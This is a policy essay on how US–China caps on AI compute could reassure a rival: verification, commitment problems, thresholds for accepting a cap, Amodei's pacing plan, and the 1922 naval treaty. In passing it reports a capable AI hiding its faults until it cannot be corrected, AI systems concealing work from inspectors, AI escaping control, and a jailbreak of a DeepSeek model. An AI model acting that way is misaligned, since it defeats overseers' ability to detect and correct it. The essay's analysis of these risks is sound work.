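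Jervis explains why a state needs both to see a breach and to have time to respond. Aggressors usually need time to build offensive weapons and find it hard to hide them, so a peaceful state can keep its defences low until it notices a change. Inspection gives it earlier warning. But warning helps only if it leaves time to act, and a government can copy a finished AI model far faster than it can build a fleet.

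The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is reassuring in two respects. It would require the United States to give up its technological lead, as they admit, and it would make compliance visible by putting Chinese inspectors inside American data centres. Other caps fail in less obvious ways.

### Caps that would not reassure

A cap does little to reassure a rival if a government seeking dominance would accept it almost as readily as any other government. For example, Washington might offer to ban training runs above 10^28 FLOP, 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, when no American company plans to go beyond 10^27. If a government seeking dominance would accept such a cap 95% of the time and any other government 98% of the time, China's estimate of the chance that Washington seeks dominance would fall only from 50% to 49%. The cap would be more reassuring later if companies wanted larger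 runs and the government still held them to it. Until then, Beijing could not easily tell whether the cap was stopping any runs, because companies keep most of their training plans secret. If a company cancelled a half-built data centre to comply, that would be better evidence than the treaty text.

A low training cap can have the opposite problem and leave the leader with far more chips than it needs. Suppose the United States has 5 million H100-equivalents, accepts a cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run and leaves 4 million of the chips idle. At half speed, those 4 million could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in six days. Inspectors would see it start, but China would have little time to respond. China might also ask why the United States was keeping the chips at all. Neville Chamberlain raised a similar question in January 1939, when Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain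 replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more weapons for.

One remedy is to make the idle chips useless for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model during training, while a chip that writes text for users sends out very little. Inspectors could therefore divide a stock into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The groups could still run existing models, and inspectors would not need to read any code.

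At half speed, 128 H100s would take about six months to perform 10^24 FLOP and almost 500 years to perform 10^27. To use all 4 million idle chips in one run, the United States would have to reconnect more than 31,000 such groups, which would take time and be hard to hide. The arrangement would not reassure a rival that feared a huge AI workforce.

Timing can undermine a cap too. A training cap doesn't restrict existing models, so a leader that signs after building a far stronger model keeps its advantage. A government that wanted dominance might be especially keen on such a deal. Suppose it would accept 80% of the time, while a government with no such aim would accept only 60% of the time because it saw less value in freezing its position. Signing would then raise China's estimate of the chance that the leader wants dominance from 50% to 57%. To reassure China, the cap would have to restrict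 how the leader used the model it already had, for example by limiting the number of copies it could run.

The leader could also make its rival less vulnerable to the model. Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington pay for large-scale repairs to open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Chinese networks run much of the same code, so the repairs would also close holes that an American model could exploit. A government that planned to break into those networks would have reason to leave the holes open, so paying for the repairs would also signal that Washington has no such plan. Jervis warns that a state that makes its rival safer loses some of its power to coerce it, and that the rival may use its new security to protect itself while it commits hostile acts.

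### Agreements that one president can cancel

Even a well-designed cap lasts only as long as governments keep to it. Jervis points out that even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors, and that a state content with the present order may later become dissatisfied. Two American withdrawals give Beijing reason to worry about this.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles, so that neither could expect to strike first and then block the reply. The Senate approved it 88 to 2. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the treaty ended in June 2002 without a vote in Congress. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had less legal protection, because President Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, although international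 inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

A ratified treaty thus proved no harder for a president to leave than an informal deal. Public promises did not help much either. Fearon's theory relies on domestic audiences punishing leaders who break their word, but Trump had campaigned against the Iran deal, so leaving it kept his word to his voters. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) defines tying hands as making it impossible or too costly to break a commitment. By that standard, neither agreement tied the hands of a later president.

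The other side's losses depended on how quickly Washington could act after leaving an agreement. The United States installed its first interceptor in Alaska in July 2004, two years after the missile treaty ended. A few dozen interceptors could not have stopped Russia's thousands of warheads. Iran was in a weaker position. It had shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete in return for relief from sanctions. Washington restored the sanctions in two stages within 180 days of leaving, but Iran needed much longer to rebuild what it had given up.

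An American AI cap could be easier to undo than either agreement. A president could order a large training run on existing chips, and the result might be ready within days or weeks. Notice periods would not solve this, since a government that breaks a cap can also break the notice clause. Steps that no successor can quickly reverse, such as the limit on chip production in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, are more convincing.

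The secure processors that could count a chip's operations might serve the same purpose. Scher and Thiergart suggest that these processors could also control which other chips an AI chip may connect to, and that the processor's case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. If large clusters needed permission from both governments, a president who cancelled the agreement would have to give up those chips or find a way past the device.

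A president can also weaken a cap without withdrawing from it. Schelling compares this to a child told not to go in the water, who sits with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling him not to swim out of sight. An American government might exempt one military project, then classify some post-training as testing, then ask for a higher limit because methods had changed. No single step would justify a Chinese withdrawal. Precise definitions would help, although Schelling doubts that anyone can write a commitment without some ambiguity.

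### When the follower inspects the leader

The proposals discussed so far mostly involve two governments accepting similar duties. Scher and Thiergart also sketch a scenario where most of the duties fall on the United States. They present it as plausible rather than as their main forecast, and set it in early 2026, which has passed without such an agreement.

In the story, an American company working with the government builds a system that can do almost any job a person could do remotely. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and nobody steals the system. Chinese leaders fear that Americans will use it to start runaway progress, often called an intelligence explosion, and they threaten war if American development continues. To avoid a conflict that might turn nuclear, the two governments sign an agreement that lets China check that American AI is advancing slowly. China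 has few chips to inspect, so most monitoring takes place in the United States. Washington might also give China the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains, perhaps in return for China's restraint.

This agreement would limit the pace of American progress, which is what China fears. Such a limit is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because inspectors would have to look for better methods, small experiments and AI systems doing research on AI, as well as long computations. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often replace verification technology that does not exist yet. Chinese inspectors would need to count chips, install cameras and probably read code in the United States, whose government they distrust.

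China could also learn little about American motives from Washington's signature, because a government under threat of war would probably sign whether or not it sought dominance. China's confidence would have to come almost entirely from what its inspectors found.

Scher and Thiergart also warn that many of today's verification methods may fail once AI systems match human experts. In a security study they cite, the most serious threat to a data centre is an operation by 1,000 skilled people with a budget of up to $1 billion. They suggest that such an operation might one day involve 100,000 AI systems that match or exceed human experts. In their story, the United States already has a system of roughly that quality and could use it to hide work from Chinese inspectors. The agreement would be most convincing if it also limited what the system could do, and if China received tools to detect intrusions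 and concealment.

Washington would need an assurance of its own. Schelling distinguishes between threats meant to prevent an action and threats meant to force one, and finds that assurances are harder to give with the second kind. Someone who orders an opponent to move back a mile also has to convince the opponent that a demand for a second mile won't follow. If China could force the United States to slow down by threatening war, American leaders would want to know why it would not threaten war again to make them stop completely or hand over their newest models. A long record of keeping such promises would help, but the two governments have no such record in AI.

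## Why a leading state might accept a narrower lead

In Scher and Thiergart's story, the United States admits Chinese inspectors because China threatens war. Washington might also choose a cap before anyone threatened it, if it decided that a smaller lead would leave it safer than a larger one. The argument for that choice has four premises:

1. A rival that expects lasting subordination may sabotage the leader's AI, or attack, while it still can.
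2. The leader cannot calm this fear by promising not to use its dominance, because nobody could hold it to the promise once it was dominant.
3. A cap limits how far power shifts in the first place, so it does not rest on that promise.
4. The harm a cap prevents is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up.

### Whether a frightened rival would strike

The best-known account of how a rival might strike is mutual assured AI malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state that sees a rival bidding for dominance through AI to sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks, and say it could go on to openly attack power plants and data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would gain from making the bid. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition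 in which neither superpower could launch its nuclear weapons and survive. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage already exists, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage.

Critics, including analysts at RAND and MIRI, doubt that threatening to sabotage AI projects would deter states as nuclear weapons do. Everyone recognises a nuclear launch, but AI progress has no obvious point at which it becomes a bid for dominance, so a rival could easily attack too early or too late. Sabotage might only delay a project, and the attacker might not know whether it had worked. Bombing an American data centre could start a war with a nuclear power, so Washington may not believe that Beijing would do it. A leading state that did believe the threat might hide its data centres or hurry to finish before an attack.

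These are good reasons not to rely on sabotage to keep the peace, but they weaken the case for a cap less, because an attack that fails can still start a war. The first premise would fail if Beijing would rather accept subordination than take any serious risk. Weaker states have sometimes chosen the risk. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that American industry was far larger than their own, but they attacked the United States anyway, partly because an American oil embargo was weakening Japan every month. American chip controls put China in a loosely similar position. But Japan did not face nuclear weapons, and it was already fighting a war in China that it refused to give up.

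Chinese leaders may not feel this pressure yet. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said they probably think time is on their side. He expects them to realise at some point that the American advantage in chips will keep them behind, and that even six months of the United States alone having superintelligence would be dangerous for them. If he is right, the risk of an attack would rise just as the lead became most valuable and Washington became least willing to give any of it up.

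A frightened rival can also do harm without attacking anyone, by taking risks with its own AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people play a race over at least five rounds. In each round a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize but could lose everything, with a risk that depended on how often they had chosen the unsafe option. A player half a step behind could catch up only by choosing the unsafe option when the other player did not. The study found that falling behind drives unsafe choices. The players risked only their own winnings, though, while an accident with advanced AI could harm both countries.

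### Why a promise would not be enough

War is costly for both sides, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and asks why states sometimes fail to reach them. One reason is that each state has private information about its own strength and gains by bluffing. Another is the commitment problem, in which a settlement exists but one side would later have reason to break it. Fearon uses this problem to explain preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival that is growing stronger. In his account, the rival's growth leads to war only because the rising state cannot bind itself to respect today's settlement once it is strong enough to demand a better one.

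Suppose the United States and China are in dispute over things worth 100 points this year and 900 over all later years. A war would settle the whole dispute, but each side would lose 50 points by fighting it. China has a 40% chance of winning today, so it can expect 350 points from fighting now, and the United States can expect 550. Both would do better with a deal that gave China 375 and the United States 625. But suppose American AI will cut China's chance of winning to 10% by next year. China could then expect only 40 points from fighting over the remaining 900, so Washington would have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if Washington gave up all 100 points this year, China would end up with about 140, so it would do better to attack now and expect 350.

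Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind surprise attacks by states that gain from striking first, and behind disputes over something that will affect the two sides' later bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Computing power is similar, because the state that has more of it now can expect to be stronger in later talks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war shortly before one state reaches superintelligence.

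The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to impose its will on the Soviet Union, but this is limited evidence that it would show similar restraint with superintelligence. It had few bombs at first and could not have been sure of winning with them. Stalin did not count on American restraint, and tested his own bomb in 1949. Kokotajlo also points out that a president cannot easily use nuclear weapons to take over his own country, whereas superintelligence would help whoever controlled it win struggles at home as well as abroad. China would therefore have to trust both the present American government and whoever won such a struggle.

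### What a cap changes

Suppose a cap keeps China's later chance of winning at 35%. China could then expect 265 points from fighting later, so Washington would have to leave it at least that much, whatever Washington's intentions. If Washington also conceded 85 points this year, China would do as well by waiting as by attacking now. In this example, peace is possible only if China's later chance of winning is at least one in three, and at exactly one in three Washington would have to concede all 100 points this year. The leader can therefore keep gaining under a cap, as long as it doesn't gain too much or too fast for the rival to accept.

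Washington could break a cap, just as it could break a promise not to abuse its dominance, but China would be better able to respond to a broken cap. If Washington broke the cap early, China would still have most of its present strength and could race, retaliate or withdraw its own concessions, whereas it could do little once it was already dominated. A cap has this advantage only if China can detect a breach in time to respond.

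Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement limited research but let countries keep building chips, the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute by the time the agreement collapsed. The race would then resume much faster, and the shift in power that the cap was supposed to prevent would come later but more suddenly. His plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls for destroying the data centres built since the deal if the deal breaks down. Each side could hold switches that disable the other's new chips. Alternatively, the two sides could build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bombing the owner's territory. Both states would have accepted this arrangement in advance, unlike mutual assured AI malfunction, but each would have to let an adversary destroy a growing part of its economy if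 the deal failed. A limit on chip production, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would leave less to destroy.

The commitment problem also applies to China. Compared with an open race, a cap shifts future power towards China, which cannot bind itself to be restrained if it catches up. A cap that held back only the United States would replace China's fear of American dominance with an American fear of Chinese dominance. The idea that a leader might accept a narrower lead is more convincing for caps that restrict both states, because the leader then gives up a growing advantage without inviting its rival to overtake it. The United States accepted such limits on battleships in 1922 and on missile defences in 1972, although it was ahead or could probably have pulled ahead.

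### When the trade is worth it

Suppose American leaders give an uncapped lead a value of 100 if nothing goes wrong, a capped lead a value of 80, and any disaster a value of zero. A disaster could be a war, successful sabotage, or AI that escapes control. If the cap leaves a 5% risk of disaster, the capped lead is worth 95% of 80, or 76. An uncapped lead with a 10% risk is worth 90, so Washington should refuse the cap. With a 30% risk it is worth only 70, so Washington should accept. The two options have equal value when the uncapped risk is 24%.

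In general, the cap is better when

p > 1 − v(1 − q)

where p is the risk of disaster without the cap, q is the risk with it, and v is the value of the capped lead as a fraction of the uncapped one.

| Value of the capped lead | Risk with the cap | The cap is better if the uncapped risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 24% |
| 90% | 5% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 1% | 20.8% |
| 80% | 15% | 32% |

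The value of the capped lead matters most, because people disagree about it most. Someone who thinks second place in AI is almost as good as a big first place would accept a cap even if racing carried only a modest risk of disaster, but someone who thinks a narrow lead is worth half as much as a wide one would have to believe that racing is more likely than not to end in disaster. The risk that remains under the cap also matters, and it has to include the chance that China cheats and secretly pulls ahead.

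Setting the value of disaster at zero favors the uncapped lead, because it treats a nuclear war as no worse than having no lead. If a disaster is as bad as an uncapped lead is good (−100), the threshold falls from 24% to 14.5%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 6.7%. As the disaster gets worse, the threshold approaches 5%, the risk under the cap, and the value of the lead matters less and less.

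The size of the risk without a cap is a guess. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that models the choice between racing and pausing, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) put the chance of a catastrophe from racing at 15%. They took this from surveys in which large shares of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as permanently losing control of AI. A 15% risk is too low to justify a cap under the first set of numbers, but just high enough if a disaster counts as −100.

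That 15% covers only one kind of disaster. Kokotajlo gives three reasons why Americans should want a deal, and thinks any one of them could be enough: AI might escape control, a president or chief executive might use it to take over the United States, and other countries might start a war to prevent either the leader's dominance or their own destruction. If these risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 27%, above the 24% threshold. But each risk counts toward the threshold only to the extent that the cap reduces it. A training cap might lower the risk of war but do little to stop an American president from misusing existing models.

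A leader's confidence in its own caution can also distort the calculation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* calls this the saviour's trap. In its model, a state that builds human-level AI first gains a prize V after paying a cost I. It has a chance π_self of keeping the AI safe, while its rival would have a chance π_rival. An unsafe AI does damage D to both states, whoever built it. A state that comes second gets none of the prize. The advantage of being first is then

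π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 10 and the damage from unsafe AI is 500. If each state has a 90% chance of keeping its AI safe, being first is worth 80 more than being second. If the leader thinks its rival's chance is only 70%, the advantage rises to 180. More than half of that comes from the belief that the rival would be careless, and each state can believe this about the other. The greater the potential damage, the harder such a leader will race. A cap on both states weakens this reason to race because it prevents the outcome the leader fears, while a cap on the leader alone strengthens it.

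### Time to make AI safe

A leading state might also accept a cap because it wants more time for itself, whatever its rival might do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can learn a great deal from studying current models, which was not true of the weaker models of 2023. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

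Kokotajlo argues that the work could take that long because tests might not give reliable feedback. Engineers usually make things safe by finding and fixing faults, but a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals might recognise its fault and hide it until nobody could correct it. Developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain models with a different design. He expects this to take more than a year and is not sure that ten years would be enough without help from AI researchers.

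If the United States stopped AI development for a year or two while China continued at full speed, an American lead of about seven months would disappear, and so would the benefit of having a careful leader. Washington therefore has a reason to want limits on China, and it might have to accept limits on itself in return.

Some analysts think the United States could slow down and lose less of its lead than this suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, argues that Chinese laboratories learn from American models, methods and data, so an American slowdown would slow them too. The article relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends this should give the Americans a 13-month lead, but Chinese laboratories recover about half of it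 by copying American models.

If each doubling of compute adds the same number of months to the lead, 16 times the compute is four doublings, each worth a little over three months. American laboratories that gave up half their compute would therefore lose about three months of their lead, or somewhat less because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. A capped lead could then be worth 90% of an uncapped one instead of 80%, which would lower the threshold to 14.5%. But a cap that hardly narrows the lead would hardly reduce the risk of sabotage.

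Roussel and colleagues model when a leader would slow down even if its rival did not. The model has four variables: how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how uncertain everyone is about what superintelligence requires. If both states fear losing control enough, both pause. If the race is close and both fear losing it more, both race. In a third case, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In the fourth, the leader is confident and afraid of disaster, so it pauses, while the follower sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing.

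The model concerns a complete moratorium on superintelligence and omits the possibility that the follower might attack. Its fourth case still suggests a leader that slowed down unilaterally for safety could give its rival more reason to hurry. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of its seven authors, Aguirre, proposed one of the training caps described earlier.

### A lead that may not last

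If the American lead is going to shrink anyway, Washington would do well to trade part of it while China will still offer something in return. Suppose that without an agreement the lead will fall from seven months to three within two years. An agreement that held it at four months would shorten the lead by three months now, but in two years the lead would be a month longer than it would otherwise have been. China could also accept limits that Washington could no longer demand after China had caught up.

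This reasoning works only if American officials expect the lead to shrink, and they have reason to think it may grow. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei's chips will supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If American laboratories are also getting better at preventing distillation of their models, as both Anthropic and OpenAI claim, China may lose one of the main ways it has stayed close. Measurements of the lead in 2026 do not clearly show whether it is growing or shrinking.

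Expectations also tend to make one side want an agreement when the other does not. If both governments expected the United States to lose its lead, the United States would want to bargain and China would want to wait. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because the leader finds it easy to believe that things are going well. If each side cared only about the lead, both would want a deal at the same time only when both were pessimistic about the race. A shared danger such as runaway AI is a stronger basis for a deal. In about a hundred war games that Kokotajlo's team has run, the two governments have often agreed to shut down AI together, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped control and it was too late.

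### The case for staying ahead

President Trump took the opposite view on 26 September 2026, after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*. He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was leading "by a lot". He put the lead at a year or a year and a half, and said some people put it at two years. His own estimate is about twice the average lead that Epoch AI finds for published models, although the gap may be larger for models that American companies have not released.

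*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump had said earlier that month that "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right, a capped lead is worth far less than 80% of an uncapped one. If it is worth 30%, the cap would be better only if racing had more than a 71% chance of ending in disaster. But if he is right, China also has just as strong a reason to stop the United States from winning, which makes an attack look worthwhile to Beijing.

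Anthropic's essay, published in May 2026, gives a more detailed argument for a large lead. It describes two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls, disrupted distillation and promoted American AI abroad, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington has left the gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing uses them to hack other countries and sells cheap AI around the world. Anthropic worries most about repression, because authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish their citizens, and powerful AI could remove that limit.

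The essay also argues that a close race is bad for safety. If Chinese models were just behind, American companies would feel pressure to release new models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It notes that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When CAISI testers used a common trick to get around a DeepSeek model's safeguards, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

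Roussel and colleagues agree that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when two states are level. This is a problem for anyone who wants to narrow the lead by helping China catch up, but less of one for a cap that slows both countries, because neither can then win by rushing a bigger training run. A laboratory could still cut corners to get more out of its permitted compute, so the cap would need safety rules as well. The race experiment also suggests that a rival may cut corners because it is far behind, in which case a longer American lead would make Chinese AI less safe.

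Anthropic describes an overwhelming American advantage as a powerful deterrent to aggression. That would be true of a rival that could keep what it had without fighting, but states launch preventive attacks when they expect to lose by waiting, so it matters what Chinese leaders think a dominant America would do. Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations and does not want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people, and it directs its concern at the Communist Party. That does not reassure the Party's leaders, who would decide whether to attack. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, although this doesn't make its argument wrong.

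Another argument for staying ahead is that a lead gives the leader leverage in negotiations. Anthropic thinks that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the American advantage is large. Defenders of export controls add that Beijing will accept limits only if the alternative is a race it is losing, and that a country should disarm as part of a treaty and not before one. That is a good reason to keep the lead until there is an agreement, but it doesn't explain why the leader would ever give it up. A larger lead makes China more willing to bargain, but it also makes Washington less willing to stop racing and gives China more to fear in the meantime.

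Export controls can also make an agreement harder to check. Kokotajlo points out that if smugglers have brought in many of China's chips, the Chinese government may not know where they are, and so could not prove that it was complying even if it wanted to. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps for combining restraint with a lead. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, so that they can check the companies' safety claims. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei would let developers keep training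 new models but wants them to take enough time to make each one safe.

Amodei opposes slowing down while Chinese laboratories are free to continue, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and backs tighter controls on chips, smuggling, rented data centres and distillation. He expects a wider lead over the next three to five years to give both sides more room to negotiate limits afterwards. The first agreements would be narrow, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and tests of powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI that improves AI might follow, and a full pause would come last, if ever. In early 2025, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he already wanted to keep a two-year lead through export controls and use part of it to work on safety.

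The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he asks the United States to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if China slows down more, which is the purpose of the chip controls. But the plan does little for a rival that fears dominance. It asks China to fall further behind for three to five years, possibly the years when AI matters most, in return for the prospect of talks at the end. By then the United States would have less need to offer anything, and China could not hold it to an offer. Beijing's initial reaction was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI and protect American hegemony.

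In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause and defended export controls, but also proposed a law that would include speed limits. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ninety days is about two-fifths of a seven-month lead, but a 90-day wait would shorten the lead by less than that, because other work would continue and Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from. Chinese officials who fear American dominance would gain little from such a law, because Washington could repeal it at any time and the chip controls would remain in force.

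## Equal, proportional and one-sided caps

Amodei's plan would slow American companies by law while chip controls held China back. A treaty limiting both countries would have to state how much each may keep, and a rule that sounds fair can put nearly all the burden on one side. Suppose the leader has 10 units of chips and the follower has 2, the five-to-one ratio Epoch AI estimated for the United States and China in 2025.

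### Five ways to divide the chips

Negotiators could set an equal ceiling that limits each country to the same amount, here 4 units. They could also have each country give up half of what it has, or freeze both at their current levels. A fixed ratio would let the follower hold a set fraction of what the leader holds. In the table, that fraction is three-fifths and the leader is cut to 5 units. A one-sided cap would limit only the leader, here to 4 units.

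The last two columns show how long a large training run would take each country if it used all its chips. The run takes the leader six months today. The table assumes the follower has built as many chips as the treaty allows.

| Design | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's run | Follower's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, today | 10 | 2 | 5:1 | 6 months | 30 months |
| Equal ceiling of 4 | 4 | up to 4 | 1:1 | 15 months | 15 months |
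| Equal halving | 5 | 1 | 5:1 | 12 months | 60 months |
| Freeze | 10 | 2 | 5:1 | 6 months | 30 months |
| Fixed ratio of 5:3 | 5 | up to 3 | 5:3 | 12 months | 20 months |
| Cap of 4 on the leader alone | 4 | no limit | open | 15 months | open |

The equal ceiling of 4 units requires the leader to give up 6 of its 10 units, while the follower gives up nothing and may double its stock of 2. Although its text treats both countries alike, the ceiling limits only the leader until the follower reaches 4 units. It eases the follower's fear of dominance more than any other design that limits both sides. It also adds to the leader's fear of an equal rival, and American critics could fairly say that their country had made all the concessions. These effects depend on the level of the ceiling. A ceiling of 12 units would require no cuts and would let the leader grow by a fifth and the follower sixfold.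 If the ceiling were 1 unit, both would have to cut, the leader by 9 units and the follower by 1.

Equal halving takes the same share from both countries, so it sounds just as fair. But the leader can still run five times as many copies of a model, and the treaty now forbids the follower to close the gap. The follower gains some warning, because the leader's large run takes a year instead of six months. However, the follower's own run is delayed even more, so the leader would finish 48 months ahead instead of 24. Halving therefore reduces the follower's fear of a sudden breakout but increases its fear of permanent inferiority.

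A freeze is the easiest design to start, because nobody has to destroy anything. Its value to the follower depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute, the follower has 2, and the leader would add 10 more in the next year. If export controls held the follower to a tenth of the leader's growth, the totals would be 20 and 3, or nearly seven to one, and a freeze at five to one would protect the follower. If the follower could buy chips freely and added half as much as the leader, the totals would be 20 and 7, or less than three to one, and a freeze would hold the follower back. A follower that expects to narrow the gap would therefore see a freeze as locking in its disadvantage. The leader would keep its advantage but give up its faster growth.

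A fixed ratio lets negotiators settle somewhere between equality and the present gap. In the table, the leader gives up half its chips, as it does under equal halving, but the follower may grow from 2 units to 3. A ratio alone would still let the leader grow to 50 units and the follower to 30, so the treaty also needs a cap on the total. The follower would be much closer to the leader than it is today, which would ease its fear, but it would have to accept in writing a permanent limit below the leader's.

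Capping only the leader removes most of the follower's fear but gives the leader a strong reason to worry, because a follower that added 1 unit a year would match it in two years and then pass it. The leader might accept the cap for a limited time if the follower promised to accept the same limit once it caught up. But by then the follower would be growing faster and would have little reason to keep its promise. An equal ceiling avoids some of this problem by writing the follower's limit into the treaty while the leader still has something to offer.

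### Why the United States offered to scrap battleships

Governments have tried several of these designs on weapons. In 1921 Britain, Japan and the United States were starting a race to build capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). John Maurer explains in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) that the American building programme of 1916 would have made the US battle fleet stronger than Britain's by the mid-1920s.

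On 12 November 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to destroy nearly all of that programme. The United States would scrap 15 new ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, and 15 older ones. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* put the total at 845,740 tons. Hughes argued that one country's building programme always provoked another's, so the powers had to stop at once, and that none of them should have to sacrifice alone. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) prints his speech and lists the ships he wanted Britain and Japan to give up.

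Hughes's plan asked the United States and Japan for nearly equal percentage cuts. The Americans would scrap 63% of the tonnage they had in service or under construction, and the Japanese would scrap 60%. This would leave the Japanese fleet 60% as large as the American one, compared with about 56% if both countries finished the ships they had already started or gathered material for. Hughes asked Britain to scrap about half its tonnage, which would bring its fleet down towards the American level.

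The United States had several reasons, one of them domestic, to give up ships that would have put it ahead. President Harding had campaigned for a big navy, but many Americans opposed the cost. According to Maurer, Harding wanted an offer that would satisfy these opponents if other countries accepted it and win their support for more ships if other countries refused. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, had written in his diary a month before the offer that he believed neither Japan nor Britain would accept.

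The American advantage was also less certain than it looked, because most of it lay in unfinished ships. Britain was preparing to respond with a new generation of larger ships, and its prime minister had told friends that he would pawn his shirt before he let America dominate the seas. In the final settlement, Britain accepted an American battle fleet as large as its own and ended its alliance with Japan, which Washington had feared might be turned against the United States. Maurer adds that a year later, several American and Japanese ships would have been closer to completion and politically harder to scrap. Data centres would likewise become politically harder to cap as construction progressed.

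The other powers could learn little about American motives from Harding's offer, because it suited him whether or not they accepted it. Scrapping the ships was better evidence, since the United States could not quickly replace them.

Hughes's plan changed because Japan refused to give up the *Mutsu*, a battleship on his list that was almost finished. The United States then kept two of its own unfinished ships, and Britain won the right to build two new ones. Negotiators who tried to cap training runs might have the same argument over a model that one country had almost finished.

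### What five to three meant to Japan

The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The 5:5:3 ratio among the three largest navies gave Japan 60% of the American tonnage, though the Japanese navy had wanted 70%.

The ten percentage points mattered because of how the two navies expected to fight. American planners intended to send their fleet across the Pacific, defeat the Japanese fleet and cut off Japan's trade. The Japanese staff understood from intelligence reports that the Americans thought they needed at least three ships for every two of Japan's. The American advantage would be 1.43 to one at 70%, which was too small, and 1.67 to one at 60%, which was enough. Sadao Asada's essay on the Japanese navy in Goldstein and Maurer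 quotes Admiral Kato Kanji's explanation that both navies had studied the same problem and reached the same conclusion, which was why one insisted on 60% and the other on 70%.

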